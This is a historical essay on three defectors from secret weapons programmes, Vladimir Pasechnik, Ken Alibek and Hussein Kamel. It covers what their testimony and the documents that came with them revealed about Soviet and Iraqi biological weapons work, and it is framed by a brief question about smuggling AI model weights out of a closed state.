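# Defectors from secret weapons programmes, and whether one could carry AI model weights

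## Three men who left secret weapons programmes

A defector is a person with inside knowledge who leaves a state against its will and turns himself over to another government. Some defectors have come from secret weapons programmes in closed states, which control travel and information so tightly that outsiders can learn little about their weapons work independently. Such a defector may be the first insider the receiving government has been able to question at length.

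Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Soviet laboratory, defected to Britain in 1989. Kanatjan Alibekov, who later took the name Ken Alibek, had been second in command of the organisation that ran Pasechnik's laboratory. He reached the United States in 1992. Hussein Kamel, who ran Iraq's weapons industries, drove to Jordan in 1995. Their cases bear on whether a person could carry the model weights of an advanced AI system out of a closed state. Model weights are data, unlike a weapons scientist's experience. They are the numbers learned in training, and they make a working AI model when combined with the software and hardware to run them.

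### Biopreparat and the Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. It permits defensive research and has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972. Zilinskas (2006) reports in *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* that the Soviet leadership decided in 1971–72 to enlarge a weapons programme that dated from 1928. The Ministry of Defence kept its own institutes, and the government built a second network under civilian cover. Biopreparat, nominally a pharmaceutical concern, was at the centre of that network, and its institutes took their weapons tasks from a directorate of the Ministry of Defence.

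Laboratories that work on vaccines handle many of the same organisms as laboratories that work on weapons, so much of the work at Biopreparat would have looked lawful to a visitor. It was unlawful because of its purpose, which was to develop diseases as weapons and keep plants ready to produce them. To hide this, the government gave each secret activity a peaceful or defensive cover story, which Soviet officials called a "legend". Zilinskas gives the example of work on a dangerous virus, which an inquisitive outsider would have been told was vaccine development. He adds that most of the staff did not know what their work was ultimately for. People were given cover too. In the memoir *Biohazard* (1999), by Alibek and Handelman, Alibek recalls that he was an army colonel who never wore his uniform and carried two internal passports, one of which showed him as a civilian.

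Alibek told the US Congress in October 1999 that Biopreparat, which he had run, had about 32,000 employees and 40 facilities (Alibek (1999), in *Testimony of Dr. Kenneth Alibek*). He could only estimate the size of the whole Soviet programme, which he put at more than 60,000 people.

Western governments had suspicions well before 1989. In 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed at least 68 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but Western experts correctly suspected a laboratory leak. Christopher Davis, who joined Britain's Defence Intelligence Staff in 1987, recalled in *Dr. Christopher Davis*, an interview with the American television series Frontline, that Sverdlovsk and reports from Afghanistan and Southeast Asia had caused considerable worry in Whitehall, but that those who were worried met a lot of scepticism. Alibek said in Frontline's *Plague War*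 that British and American intelligence had been entirely convinced and that the doubters were outside scientists and consultants. Davis's account of an unsettled argument is more believable, because he worked in British intelligence and Alibek's knowledge of it was second-hand. The sceptics also had some reason for doubt, since the Southeast Asian reports, known as the "yellow rain" affair, later lost most of their scientific support.

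### Iraq's obligations after 1991

Iraq was in a different position because it had lost a war. After a coalition drove its army out of Kuwait in 1991, the United Nations Security Council passed Resolution 687, which required Iraq to declare and give up its chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. The Council created a commission, UNSCOM, which inspected and dismantled these weapons from 1991, while the International Atomic Energy Agency oversaw Iraq's nuclear work. The Council also tied the lifting of the oil embargo to Iraq's disarmament.

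By the middle of 1995 UNSCOM had supervised the destruction of large chemical stocks, had accounted for most of the missiles it knew of and was monitoring Iraqi factories. It knew less about Iraq's biological weapons work. Iraq had imported far more laboratory supplies than its hospitals could have used, but for four years it denied that it had ever had an offensive biological programme. On 1 July 1995 it admitted that it had produced biological agents, though it still denied putting any into weapons. Kamel left less than six weeks later. Outsiders therefore knew much more about Iraq before he left than they had known about Biopreparat before Pasechnik left.

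### Three departures

Pasechnik came from Stalingrad, where his parents died in the fighting of the Second World War, and began his career as a polymer researcher in Leningrad. According to The Irish Times' obituary, *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons*, the defence ministry offered him his own laboratory in 1974, with an unlimited budget and 400 scientists to recruit. He told interviewers that he understood its real purpose only once it was running, that he repeatedly tried to move some of the research to civilian ends, and that the programme distressed him more and more. Alibek, by then his superior, recalled a different concern, which Pasechnik had confided to him on the way to a railway station: he was fifty-one, faced retirement soon and did not know whether he had accomplished what he wanted. The two accounts are compatible, but neither is strong evidence, because Pasechnik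 was explaining himself to the public of his new country and Alibek was writing ten years later about a conversation he had thought little of at the time.

In October 1989 Pasechnik travelled to Paris to visit a French maker of pharmaceutical equipment. (The Irish Times reports that he was attending a scientific conference, but Alibek, who approved the trip, describes it as a visit to the company.) Moscow then called him back for a meeting of institute directors. On the morning of his flight, the colleague travelling with him found him lying fully dressed on his bed. Pasechnik embraced the man and used the Russian word for a lasting farewell. He went to the British embassy and asked for asylum. Zilinskas writes that within hours British intelligence had verified his identity and flown him to England. His wife was waiting for him at the airport in Moscow. He was the first person to defect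 from Biopreparat. The British public first read his name in January 1993, when The Spectator (1993) published an interview with him. Zilinskas dates this a year too late.

Alibek left more slowly, in stages. A physician by training, he had become first deputy chief of Biopreparat in 1988, at thirty-eight. In December 1991 he toured American sites with a Soviet delegation. He told The Independent that until then he had been convinced the United States was secretly doing the same work as he was, but the sites he saw persuaded him otherwise. He left the army on 13 January 1992. He also resigned from Biopreparat when his chief, Yury Kalinin, attached to the delegation's report a summary claiming that the visit had proved the existence of an American weapons programme. Kalinin refused to accept the resignation letter and called him a traitor.

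He then worked in Moscow for a Kazakh bank and came to believe that the security services were listening to his telephone. In June 1992 Kazakhstan's defence ministry offered him a general's rank and command of a "medical-biological directorate". He took this for weapons work and turned it down. A friend in the KGB, the Soviet security service, let him know he would never get permission to go abroad with his family. He sent word through a businesswoman in New York to an American defence official he had met on the tour. When he visited New York that September, the Americans wanted him to stay and have his family follow. He refused, went back for his wife and three children, and flew out of Moscow with them that autumn. Officials in several countries helped him, but he has resolved not to reveal how. Almost all of this account rests on his own word.

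Kamel had more power than either of the Soviet scientists. He was Saddam Hussein's cousin and son-in-law, a general, minister of industry and head of military industrialisation, and he was considered the second most powerful man in the regime until he left. The historian Amatzia Baram gives five reasons for his flight and puts a family feud first (Baram (1995), in *Turmoil in Iraq*). Saddam's son Uday had been pushing into weapons production and repair, which was Kamel's domain. On 7 August 1995 a dinner at Saddam's palace near Tikrit ended in a violent quarrel, after which someone reportedly shot and wounded one of Saddam's half-brothers. Baram wrote within months of the event, partly from press and radio reports, and his account of the dinner comes from a single source he calls usually reliable.

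At his first press conference in exile, Kamel gave a more public-spirited reason for defecting. He said Iraq was suffering because Saddam Hussein would not cooperate fully with the UN inspectors. Baram recognises that this explanation served Kamel's interests but does not dismiss it, because Kamel had a record as a pragmatist.

The convoy of luxury cars crossed into Jordan early on Tuesday 8 August. (Baram gives the 9th in one place, but that Tuesday was the 8th, which he gives elsewhere as the day Kamel left Baghdad.) The convoy carried about thirty people, including Kamel, his brother and their wives, both daughters of the president. They cleared the border in less than fifteen minutes. Half of them later chose to go home.

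### Who counts as a defector

Moving abroad does not by itself make a weapons scientist a defector. An emigrant may know as much as a defector, but he leaves with permission, or at least without anyone trying to stop him, and no government takes charge of him when he arrives. Alibek told Congress that by 1999 many former Soviet weapons scientists were living in the United States and Europe and others had gone to Iran.

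An agent in place stays at his post and reports from there. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer, did this for the British for years until the KGB brought him back to Moscow and interrogated him. He became a defector when he escaped in 1985 (Melville and Gordievsky, in *Interview with Oleg Gordievsky*). An agent can go and look when his handlers have a new question, but a defector has first-hand knowledge only of what happened before he left.

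A leaker tells the public what he knows and need not go anywhere. *Post Soviet Sakharovs* (2016) describes Russian chemical weapons scientists who had no lawful way to bypass their superiors and reach their elected leaders. They told the press about a new nerve gas and lost their jobs. A seller deals with whoever pays. Alibek told Congress about a flier from a company headed by a former Soviet weapons scientist, which offered partners its expertise in genetic engineering. The stated purpose was vaccine production, so a seller can be hard to tell from an ordinary businessman.

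Alibek once rejected the label "defector". "I did not defect. I love my country," he told the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL (1998) in an interview published on 2 March. He said he had left his post in 1991, gone home to Kazakhstan and found that he could not stay there. By the next year he had accepted the word, though his account of the facts had not changed. He spoke to Congress of "my defection in 1992", and he uses the same term in *Biohazard*.

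By the fuller account in the memoir, he was a defector, despite his denial. In that account he was living in Moscow, put off a KGB captain who wanted to see him, and left in secret because the authorities would not have let his family go. He had arranged his reception with American officials beforehand and knew that they would expect to hear everything. His denial has some basis, because he had resigned from both his posts, the country he had sworn to serve no longer existed, and in April 1992 President Yeltsin had banned the work whose secrets he knew. But resigning did not give him permission to leave the country. In 1998 he was probably objecting to the suggestion of disloyalty. Igor Gouzenko, the cipher clerk who left the Soviet embassy in Ottawa in 1945, similarly insisted later that he had "escaped", as The Daily Beast's *The Spy Who Started the Cold War* recounts.

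Kamel is a harder case. He had the knowledge, and he certainly left against the state's will, since Saddam Hussein at once sent Uday and another relative to Amman to get him back and King Hussein turned them away. But Kamel called for a change of regime and hoped to lead it, and did not mean to put himself in anyone's hands. He soon found that he had little control over this. Most of the Iraqi opposition was ambivalent or hostile towards him. The king at first let him speak against Baghdad, but after strong reactions inside Jordan, senior officials implied that he would no longer be allowed to. Kamel was therefore in the king's hands, whatever he had intended, because his host could decide whether he held a press conference. His ambition does affect how far to trust him, because it gave him a reason to tell foreigners what would win their support, and possibly to keep back what he might want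 later.

### What a defector can bring

Testimony is what a defector can say about a programme's sites, people, aims, results and concealment. It takes no effort to carry and no border guard can find it, but it depends on the defector's memory and honesty. The receiving government obtains it by debriefing, the systematic questioning of a defector.

Documents do not fade in this way, and experts can examine them for forgery. Gouzenko walked out of his embassy with more than a hundred documents. A man's departure can also bring to light papers he did not carry, as happened in Iraq.

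Know-how is skill gained by practice that written instructions do not fully capture. A defector can pass it on only by working or teaching, not through interviews. Materials are physical things, such as samples or equipment, that a laboratory can test without relying on the defector's word. For example, the Soviet pilot Viktor Belenko brought a whole MiG-25 fighter to Japan in 1976.

How much a defector has of any of these depends on his position in the programme. Kamel had the widest view, because the heads of Iraq's nuclear, missile and biological work all served under him. But he had risen from the palace guard and was not a scientist, and the people with the know-how stayed in Baghdad.

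Pasechnik directed an institute in Leningrad, one of Biopreparat's five main ones. It worked on processes and equipment because the rules kept the most dangerous organisms out of the city. He knew that work in detail as a scientist, but he knew less about the rest of the network, where he was one director among many.

Alibek oversaw all of Biopreparat and dealt regularly with the military, but some information was kept from him too. He writes that early in 1988 the general who commanded the army's biological weapons directorate called him to a meeting with three General Staff officers and asked him to help calculate how long it would take to prepare long-range missiles with biological warheads. He worked out an answer. The officers did not tell him which cities the missiles were meant for, and he did not ask. Zilinskas holds that the military side of the programme was larger and more important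 than Biopreparat, and that outsiders still know almost nothing about it, at least from published sources. Alibek told Congress that Biopreparat had over half of the programme's people and facilities. In Zilinskas's judgement, nobody from the Ministry of Defence had spoken truthfully about its share by 2006, so the only insider estimate of the split came from Biopreparat's side.

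## What Pasechnik and Alibek told Britain and the United States

The two Soviet scientists gave mainly testimony to the governments that took them in. Its value depended on how much those governments already knew, and in 1989 British analysts knew a fair amount. Davis told Frontline that by the middle to late 1980s he and his colleagues firmly believed the Soviet Union had a substantial secret biological weapons programme. They had "quite a lot of the bones", he said, and a little flesh here and there, but they lacked detail, especially about the weapons themselves.

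American officials had already published some of what they believed about Soviet biological weapons. The Defense Intelligence Agency issued an unclassified booklet, *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* (1986), in response to requests from Congress, the armed forces and the public. Earlier in the year Pasechnik defected, the US State Department (1989) asked Moscow to be more open about its biological work. Its first question was about a military institute in Sverdlovsk, the city where anthrax had broken out ten years before.

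### What an institute director could describe

Neither government has published its record of either debriefing, and no release from 2025 or 2026 has come to light. A Downing Street file on biological and chemical weapons policy, covering January 1989 to May 1991, is still closed according to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Defence (Biological and chemical weapons)*, a catalogue entry that doesn't include the file's text. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that the historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas got far more from interviews with former Soviet scientists and others than from declassified official records. The public therefore knows about the debriefings mostly from what the two defectors, and Davis, who helped question Pasechnik, later chose to tell journalists and legislators.

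Analysts had argued about whether a Soviet programme would be tactical, meant for the battlefield, or strategic, meant to decide a whole war by striking the enemy's homeland. The message Davis remembered best was on a piece of paper his superior handed him shortly after Pasechnik reached Britain. His heart sank as he read it, because it meant that all or a large part of the programme was strategic. Davis explained that the choice of diseases pointed to this, since plague and smallpox spread from person to person and so suit an attack on a large civilian population.

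Pasechnik reasoned in a similar way in his first interview, with the journalist Mark Urban. He doubted that biological shells would be of much use in battle, because the fighting could be over before anyone fell ill. He thought that plague used against a city of 100,000 people would kill about half of them and cause panic across the country (Urban (1993), in *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret*). This was a weapons scientist's judgement of how the weapons could be used, and neither Davis nor Urban reports that he had seen a war plan or a list of targets.

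He could speak with more authority about how the network fitted together. Biopreparat, in Urban's account, had 25,000 employees and spent 100 million roubles a year in the 1980s. Its centre at Obolensk, outside Moscow, worked with the dangerous bacteria, and its centre at Koltsovo in Siberia worked with viruses. Pasechnik's own institute in Leningrad used harmless vaccine strains to study how to make the agents more effective as weapons. Other people ran open-air trials on animals on an island in the Aral Sea. Taken singly, most of these places had a plausible civilian purpose. Once Pasechnik had explained how the work was divided among them, analysts had good reason to treat them as parts of one programme. (His obituary in the Guardian, by Wright (2001), in *Vladimir Pasechnik*, gives Biopreparat only several thousand scientists and technicians. That need not conflict with 25,000 employees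 of all kinds.)

Pasechnik said that Biopreparat's council decided in 1984 to begin very intensive work on plague the following year. One aim was a strain that would survive the antibiotics Western doctors would give their patients. Pasechnik told Urban that these experiments had not succeeded by the time he left. When Frontline asked Davis whether the Soviets ever had such a "super plague", he said it was very difficult to tell, and that one had to assume they either had it or were close. That assumption is sensible for planning a defence, but it is not a finding, and of the two men only Pasechnik had first-hand knowledge of the work.

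Nobody told Pasechnik directly why his institute existed, and he inferred its purpose from top-secret papers that crossed his desk. He could therefore describe the work well but say little about who had decided on it, or why. He said he learned only after defecting that the work broke the Biological Weapons Convention. That claim was convenient for him in his new country, but other Biopreparat scientists said the same, and *Pravda* had reported the Convention's entry into force without printing the articles that contain the prohibition. He also had no first-hand knowledge of the institutes run by the Ministry of Defence, which kept the weapons, and his information ended in October 1989.

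### What the deputy director added

Alibek arrived in the autumn of 1992, three years after Pasechnik. By then the British and Americans had protested, sent a team to look at four sites, and heard Boris Yeltsin admit that the programme had existed. Alibek's testimony could confirm Pasechnik's, but it did not prompt any of these events.

Alibek said Biopreparat had 32,000 employees, while Urban put the number at 25,000. Davis spoke of some 50 establishments and Alibek of 40, some of them fronts that did only legitimate work. These differences could easily come from counting a sprawling organisation in different years and drawing its boundaries differently. All three put the staff in the tens of thousands, but Davis's figure is not independent evidence, because he had helped to question Pasechnik and was speaking years after Alibek's arrival.

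Alibek's larger addition was about finished weapons. He told Congress that the Soviet Union had stockpiled hundreds of tons of anthrax, and dozens of tons each of smallpox and plague. In Frontline's *Dr. Kanatjan Alibekov*, he said the Ministry of Defence held these stocks at its own sites, and he believed it had destroyed them around the end of the 1980s. He also described plants that did other work in peacetime but could switch to making weapons if ordered. He thought these plants would let Russia restart production within two or three months, in which case an inspector who found no stockpile would have learned little about Russia's ability to produce weapons.

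Alibek had worked inside the programme and could answer the question that had troubled Davis. He testified that Soviet doctrine divided biological weapons into strategic ones, for distant countries such as the United States, and "operational" ones, for targets well behind the front, and that it gave them no battlefield use. He also confirmed that the programme set out to make treatable diseases resist treatment. He and Pasechnik probably meant different kinds of plague, which would explain why their accounts seem to conflict. Alibek listed plague among the completed weapons, and ordinary plague could have been in the stockpile for years while the antibiotic-resistant kind was still an experiment.

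The agreement between Pasechnik and Alibek is some evidence for their accounts, because Alibek had run a production plant and attended meetings to which Pasechnik, as a director in Leningrad, was not invited. But both men came from the same organisation, and historians dispute some of Alibek's other claims.

Alibek also knew how the concealment worked. He told Frontline that the Soviet government began to feel outside pressure in 1986–87 and asked his organisation whether it could open some sites to visitors without revealing their purpose. The organisation studied the question for several years, and many of the scientists and managers thought it could not be done. He gave an example from his own work. The World Health Organization had agreed to only two stores of smallpox virus, one in Atlanta and one at an institute in Moscow, but Koltsovo was working on smallpox too. Alibek visited the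 health minister several times to ask him to move the Moscow collection to Koltsovo, so that the scientists there would have a lawful reason for the work they were already doing. Alibek dated these visits to the beginning of the 1990s, after Pasechnik had defected, so Pasechnik could not have told the British about them.

### Moscow prepares its answer

British officials wrote papers on the debriefing, which went up through Whitehall to the prime minister. They brought in the Americans "extremely early on", Davis said, as was normal between the two countries. The leaders were slower to use this information. George Bush met Mikhail Gorbachev at Malta on 2 and 3 December 1989, about five weeks after Pasechnik's defection, and did not bring it up. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, points out that they had much else to discuss, because the Berlin Wall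 had just fallen and Gorbachev's power at home was waning.

Hoffman, a journalist, could also follow the Soviet side through the papers of Vitaly Katayev. Katayev worked in the Central Committee's department for the defence industry and kept diaries from 1974 onwards, according to the Online Archive of California's *Register of the Vitalii Leonidovich Kataev papers*. He also kept copies of internal papers, which are now at the Hoover Institution in California, so anyone can read how Soviet officials prepared for the accusation. Most of the British and American papers behind the accusation are still secret.

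The first of these papers is a draft memorandum of 19 December 1989 about the Sverdlovsk outbreak. It notes that people at home and abroad kept asking about the cause, and records a high-level decision to keep saying it was natural. It also hints that the military compound might have been involved.

On 5 January 1990 the Foreign Ministry tried to soften this position slightly. It sent fifteen people a draft resolution that proposed telling Western governments an investigation was under way and exchanging some information with the Americans. Five days later Dmitri Yazov, the defence minister, objected. He wrote that there had been no accident at the compound, and that an exchange would contradict everything the Soviet Union had said about never having had biological weapons. The next day Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, withdrew what he called "unfortunate ambiguous wording". Two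 Central Committee staff members, one of them Katayev, then complained that Karpov had had "no right to disclose" anything about biological weapons.

As Hoffman summarises them, these papers are about Sverdlovsk. Hoffman himself connects them with Pasechnik, writing that Soviet officials realised how many secrets he could expose and began to prepare for questions. The timing supports this connection, as does Yazov's objection. An honest exchange could contradict the Soviet denials only if they were false, so the objection suggests that Yazov had something to hide. By Alibek's account, the concealment predated Pasechnik's defection, and Soviet officials had been studying the problem since 1986–87. They had a chance to soften the concealment after he defected to Britain, but gave it up after six days.

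### The protest and the denials

On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors in Moscow, Rodric Braithwaite and Jack Matlock, delivered a joint protest to Alexander Bessmertnykh, the first deputy foreign minister. They told him that their governments had information about a large, secret Soviet biological weapons programme. Bessmertnykh's detailed notes of the conversation are among Katayev's papers. The two governments let Moscow know that they wanted no public discussion and hoped to settle the matter quietly.

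Biopreparat and the commission that oversaw the arms industry wrote the reply, and Alibek took it to Karpov at the Foreign Ministry. According to Alibek, Karpov said he knew who Alibek was and what he did, and that nothing in the document was true.

Gorbachev had meanwhile asked for an explanation. On 15 May 1990, the day after the protest, Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for the military industries, sent him and Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, a letter on the history of the programme. Hoffman calls it very selective and concludes that Soviet officials were lying to one another, including the president. After receiving the letter, Gorbachev had at least some of the facts in writing and could no longer honestly tell a foreign leader that he knew nothing. His earlier role is less clear, although the Politburo had discussed destroying the biological stockpiles as early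 as November 1986. Pasechnik had always assumed that many senior people must have known, because Biopreparat cost so much.

Zaikov also told Gorbachev that the Americans were doing the same. Some Soviet officials may have believed this, partly because of an American deception campaign in the late 1960s that falsely suggested the United States had a secret biological weapons programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the campaign "a horrendous mistake" and think it may have strengthened a belief in Moscow that the American programme had never ended.

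On 17 May Shevardnadze took the American secretary of state, James Baker, on a sightseeing trip to the monastery at Zagorsk. They rode in Shevardnadze's limousine with only two interpreters, and Baker handed him a short paper on what the United States knew. Baker recalled Shevardnadze answering that "he didn't think it could be so, but he would check it out". Zagorsk was also home to the Ministry of Defence's virus institute, where Alibek later said the ministry stored its smallpox.

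Bush raised the subject privately with Gorbachev at Camp David on 2 June. Margaret Thatcher saw Gorbachev in the Kremlin six days later, and the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Soviet Union* (2016) lists biological weapons among the subjects they covered. The published text of *Prime Minister's Meeting with President Gorbachev in the Kremlin*, the record by her private secretary, Powell (1990), contains no passage on biological weapons and ends with a note that the remaining paragraphs are not printed. Most of the published pages concern German unification and NATO, and in them Thatcher promised Gorbachev her full support for his reforms, in private and in public. The British government opened its file on the visit in December 2016 but held back eight documents, according to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Soviet Union (Prime Minister's visit to the Soviet Union, June 1990)* (2016).

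Baker gave Shevardnadze a second paper in July. Officials met in Zaikov's office on the 27th and 30th to write the answer Shevardnadze would give Baker in Siberia on 1 August. Katayev kept a draft, *Comrade Shevardnadze's response to J. Baker's memo* (1990), and the final talking points, headed *Biological weapons*. Both contain the sentence "We have no biological weapons," along with an offer of visits to any biological site the Americans had named and an invitation for American scientists to work there.

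The officials made small changes in the final text. They added that the leadership had taken "special decisions" and sent out instructions to ensure rigorous compliance, and they offered joint research on defence against biological weapons. They removed a phrase that described the sites as ones which had raised suspicion, but left the denial unchanged. In his memoirs, Shevardnadze alluded to the episode as an unpleasant story he did not intend to tell, and added that lying is always unproductive.

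The offer was still a real concession, because the Soviet Union had never let foreign governments into these places. But it covered only the sites named in the American paper. The Americans could name only the sites they knew about, and they knew about most of the network only from what Pasechnik had told the British. He had been an institute director in Leningrad, and anything he could not have known about from that position was likely to stay off the list.

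### Four sites in January 1991

After long negotiations, a small British and American team that included Davis spent two weeks in the Soviet Union in January 1991. It went to Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad, to an immunology institute and the centre at Obolensk, both south of Moscow, and to Koltsovo. All four belonged to the nominally civilian side of the programme. The team saw none of the Ministry of Defence's institutes.

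The hosts had known for months who was coming and why. They set the length of each visit, filled much of it with speeches, allowed no video and insisted on taking any photographs themselves. Everything the visitors saw was spotless. The hosts passed off what they could as pharmaceutical work and described the rest as defensive, which the Convention allows.

At Obolensk the team came to a large steel chamber in a dark room. Davis asked for some light, and the hosts said the bulb had gone or the switch was broken. When a colleague passed him a pocket torch, a Soviet official grabbed it along with his hand and held on for some minutes. Davis thinks the man mistook it for a secret sampling device. The inside of the chamber's door was badly dented. The hosts said the door had not fitted well and workmen had used a hammer on it, but the visitors thought the dents came from explosions in tests of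 how a bomb would spread an agent.

At Koltsovo, one of the scientists mentioned work on the genes of the smallpox virus. The visitors asked whether the institute had smallpox, and the hosts said no. The tour then stopped, and the visitors waited in a room for an hour or more. Davis supposed that the hosts were telephoning their superiors to ask what to say.

Davis left certain that he had seen a weapons programme, and the other visitors left more suspicious than they had arrived. Their direct evidence was limited to the site's capability and the Soviets' poor explanations for it. A dented door is weak evidence by itself, but it counted for more because Pasechnik had described an explosive chamber at his own institute and explained its purpose. None of this forced Gorbachev to admit anything, and he kept telling Western leaders that he would look into the matter until the coup against him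 in August 1991. In 1999 Alibek confirmed that the programme was still running when the team visited and that the Soviets had covered up the evidence as best they could.

The Soviet return visit in December 1991 changed Alibek's mind about the Americans. Alibek told Frontline that General Valentin Yevstigneyev, whose directorate ran the military part of the Soviet programme, threatened to dismiss the subordinates he sent on the visit if they found no evidence of an American programme.

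### Yeltsin's admission and the trilateral agreement

Russia's new government made the first public admission in 1992. On 11 April Yeltsin announced that Russia would abide by the Convention, and his decree banning further offensive work confirmed that there had been some. A few months later Russian diplomats gave the United Nations a declaration that named places where the research had gone on, including Leningrad, Obolensk and Koltsovo, all of which Pasechnik had described. The diplomats asserted that all the work had stopped on the day of the decree.

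The British and American governments did not believe them. On 24 August 1992 Douglas Hurd, the British foreign secretary, and Lawrence Eagleburger, the acting American secretary of state, wrote privately to their Russian counterpart, Andrei Kozyrev. In the letter, which Urban obtained, they said they were very concerned that parts of the programme were continuing in secret, without Yeltsin's knowledge, including work towards industrial production of an antibiotic-resistant plague. Pasechnik had known this work only as an unfinished experiment. Urban guessed that the two governments had found newer sources inside Biopreparat, and a second person from Pasechnik's institute had defected by then.

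Russian, British and American officials met in Moscow in September and agreed on terms far better than those of January 1991. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that visits to suspected sites would include unlimited access, sampling, talks with staff, and audio and video recording. Grigory Berdennikov, the Russian deputy foreign minister, told journalists that the Soviet Union had been violating the Convention. Yevstigneyev, the general who had threatened to dismiss his subordinates, also told the press that Russia had questions of its own for the British and the Americans.

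His remark pointed to the clause that undid the agreement, which made the visits reciprocal. Visits to Biopreparat's sites took place and strengthened the beliefs of the British and the Americans. But from the end of 1993, the Russian negotiators used the reciprocal clause to stop the agreement. They wanted a full set of definitions and rules before anyone visited a military site, and they asked to see American military laboratories overseas. When the diplomats conceded a point, the Defence Ministry withdrew the concession. The process had ended by 1996, and no foreign visitor had entered the military institutes that, by Alibek's account, had made and stored the weapons.

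The diplomats in Moscow may well have been as powerless as they claimed. Berdennikov told Urban that his ministry did not really know what was happening in Biopreparat: "When we speak to those people they say 'no'. So what can we do?" In December 1992, eight months after Yeltsin's decree, Urban visited Pasechnik's old institute. The new director, Yevgeny Sventitsky, told him that the institute had never been directly involved in making biological weapons. Another scientist there whispered to Urban not to believe Sventitsky.

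### Would a public accusation have worked better?

From October 1989 until Yeltsin's announcement, the British and Americans kept Pasechnik's evidence to private channels, for several good reasons. Soviet officials had denied the public charges made in the 1980s, and many Western scientists had doubted them. Davis held that on an issue of this size you have to be very sure of your ground before you criticise openly, and in the spring of 1990 the governments' evidence was largely one man's word. The governments also needed Gorbachev, who was being asked to accept a united Germany inside NATO and to sign treaties on nuclear and conventional arms. His generals already thought he was giving too much away, and a public scandal could have helped the people who wanted to remove him.

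The private approach also got results. A foreign team was inside Obolensk less than nine months after the protest. Alibek told Frontline that British and American pressure was "a kind of starting point" for dismantling the programme. He is a fairly good witness on this because he saw how his superiors reacted, although by then he also had reason to flatter his hosts.

But secrecy also made lying easier. Shevardnadze could tell Baker that there were no weapons because nobody outside a small circle would hear him say it. The same talking points include an admission that the Soviet state's "credibility and prestige" were at issue, which suggests that his drafters did fear exposure. Delay also helped the Soviet side by giving the institutes time to clean up. The people with the most reason to object never heard the accusation. Pasechnik had run an institute for years without knowing that its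 work was illegal. Davis noticed in 1991 that some of the Soviet staff seemed afraid the visitors' findings would implicate them personally under international law. A public accusation would have reached thousands of such people, at a time when Soviet citizens were already asking questions about Sverdlovsk. Britain and the United States could also have presented their evidence at the Convention's review conference in September 1991.

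On balance, the private approach was right for the first year and much harder to defend after that. Until January 1991, the two governments had one principal witness and an offer of access that they could easily have lost by going public. After the visits, they had their own experts' observations and absurd answers from the Soviets, and they had learned that private protests would produce more such answers. The eventual admission owed at least as much to the collapse of the Soviet Union as to anything Baker had handed over in private.

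Publicity would not have been enough either, since the Defence Ministry kept its institutes shut even after the Russians admitted the violation in front of journalists and signed a published agreement in September 1992. Douglas Hogg, a minister at the British Foreign Office, told Urban that the West had "limited" options beyond political pressure against a state suspected of making such weapons. The private and public protests influenced the Foreign Ministry and eventually opened Biopreparat, the part of the programme where both defectors had worked. But the generals who ran the military part kept their posts, and Alibek said that several of the colonels under them became generals.

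## What Hussein Kamel's defection brought out of Iraq

Pasechnik and Alibek gave the British and Americans mainly testimony. Kamel's flight also produced documents, far more than any defector could have carried. Iraqi officials, afraid of what he would say, led UN inspectors to them twelve days after he crossed into Jordan.

People have often confused what Kamel said with what Iraq disclosed because of him. His most important statement, that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons, stayed secret for more than seven years. In the last months of that period, American leaders were citing him in their case against Iraq.

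### Baghdad moves first

Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who headed UNSCOM, was in Baghdad from 4 to 6 August 1995 and left the day before Kamel did. Iraqi officials gave him what they called a full, final and complete disclosure of their biological programme, in which they still denied putting any agent into a weapon. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, warned him that Iraq would stop cooperating unless the Security Council had moved towards lifting sanctions by 31 August. Ekeus passed the warning to the Council on 10 August, when Kamel was already in Amman.

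UNSCOM described what followed in its October report to the Council, the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995). On 13 August the Iraqi oil minister, General Amer Rashid, wrote to Ekeus that Kamel had been hiding important information. Kamel had supposedly ordered technical staff to keep it from the inspectors and to keep the order secret from Aziz and Rashid. The next day Aziz withdrew the deadline. Ekeus recalled in April 2003, in the Los Angeles Times' *Regime's Priority Was Blueprints, Not Arsenal, Defector Told U.N.*, that he was packing for Jordan when Aziz telephoned, "almost hysterical", and begged him to come to Baghdad first.

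Ekeus went to Baghdad, where Iraqi officials told him on the evening of 17 August that Iraq had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents just before the 1991 war. The warheads were for the Al Hussein, Iraq's longer-range version of the Soviet Scud. Less than two weeks earlier, the officials had given him a disclosure they called "complete". Over the next two days they also admitted that Iraq had built and tested its own Scud-type engines.

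Kamel had not yet spoken to the UN inspectors. American, British and Jordanian intelligence officers also questioned him, and Iraqi leaders could not be sure what he was telling any of them. But they knew he had run all the banned programmes, so they had to assume he could expose any lie they kept telling.

They may also have had a political reason to placate the UN. A committee of the Iraqi Intelligence Service met on 28 August to discuss the defection, and the service's *Report by the Director of Iraq's Intelligence Service* (1995) describes it as a plot. The committee believed that King Hussein and the Americans had chosen Kamel to replace Saddam Hussein. It pointed to American exercises in Jordan and Kuwait and advised restraint to avoid a confrontation. The report does not mention weapons inspections, which is not surprising because the committee studied the intentions of foreign powers.

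### The boxes on the farm

On 20 August, about an hour before Ekeus was due to leave Baghdad, an Iraqi official told him there were some documents he should see. Two minders drove him to a farm that the Iraqis said belonged to Kamel's family. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the inspectors found more than a hundred metal trunks and boxes of papers in the farm buildings, along with tons of metals. The agency reported in a document circulated by the United Nations (1995) that the papers on nuclear weapons, together with some that Iraq had handed over in talks that week, included almost a million pages. In Frontline's *a defector's revelations*, Barton Gellman, who covered UNSCOM for The Washington Post, put the whole collection at a million pages, but the agency's count suggests that the total was higher.

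Aziz claimed that Kamel had hidden all this without the leadership's knowledge. "I didn't believe that story at all," Ekeus said later. The inspectors noticed pebbles in the dust on top of the boxes, as if someone had thrown dirt over the boxes to make them look long undisturbed.

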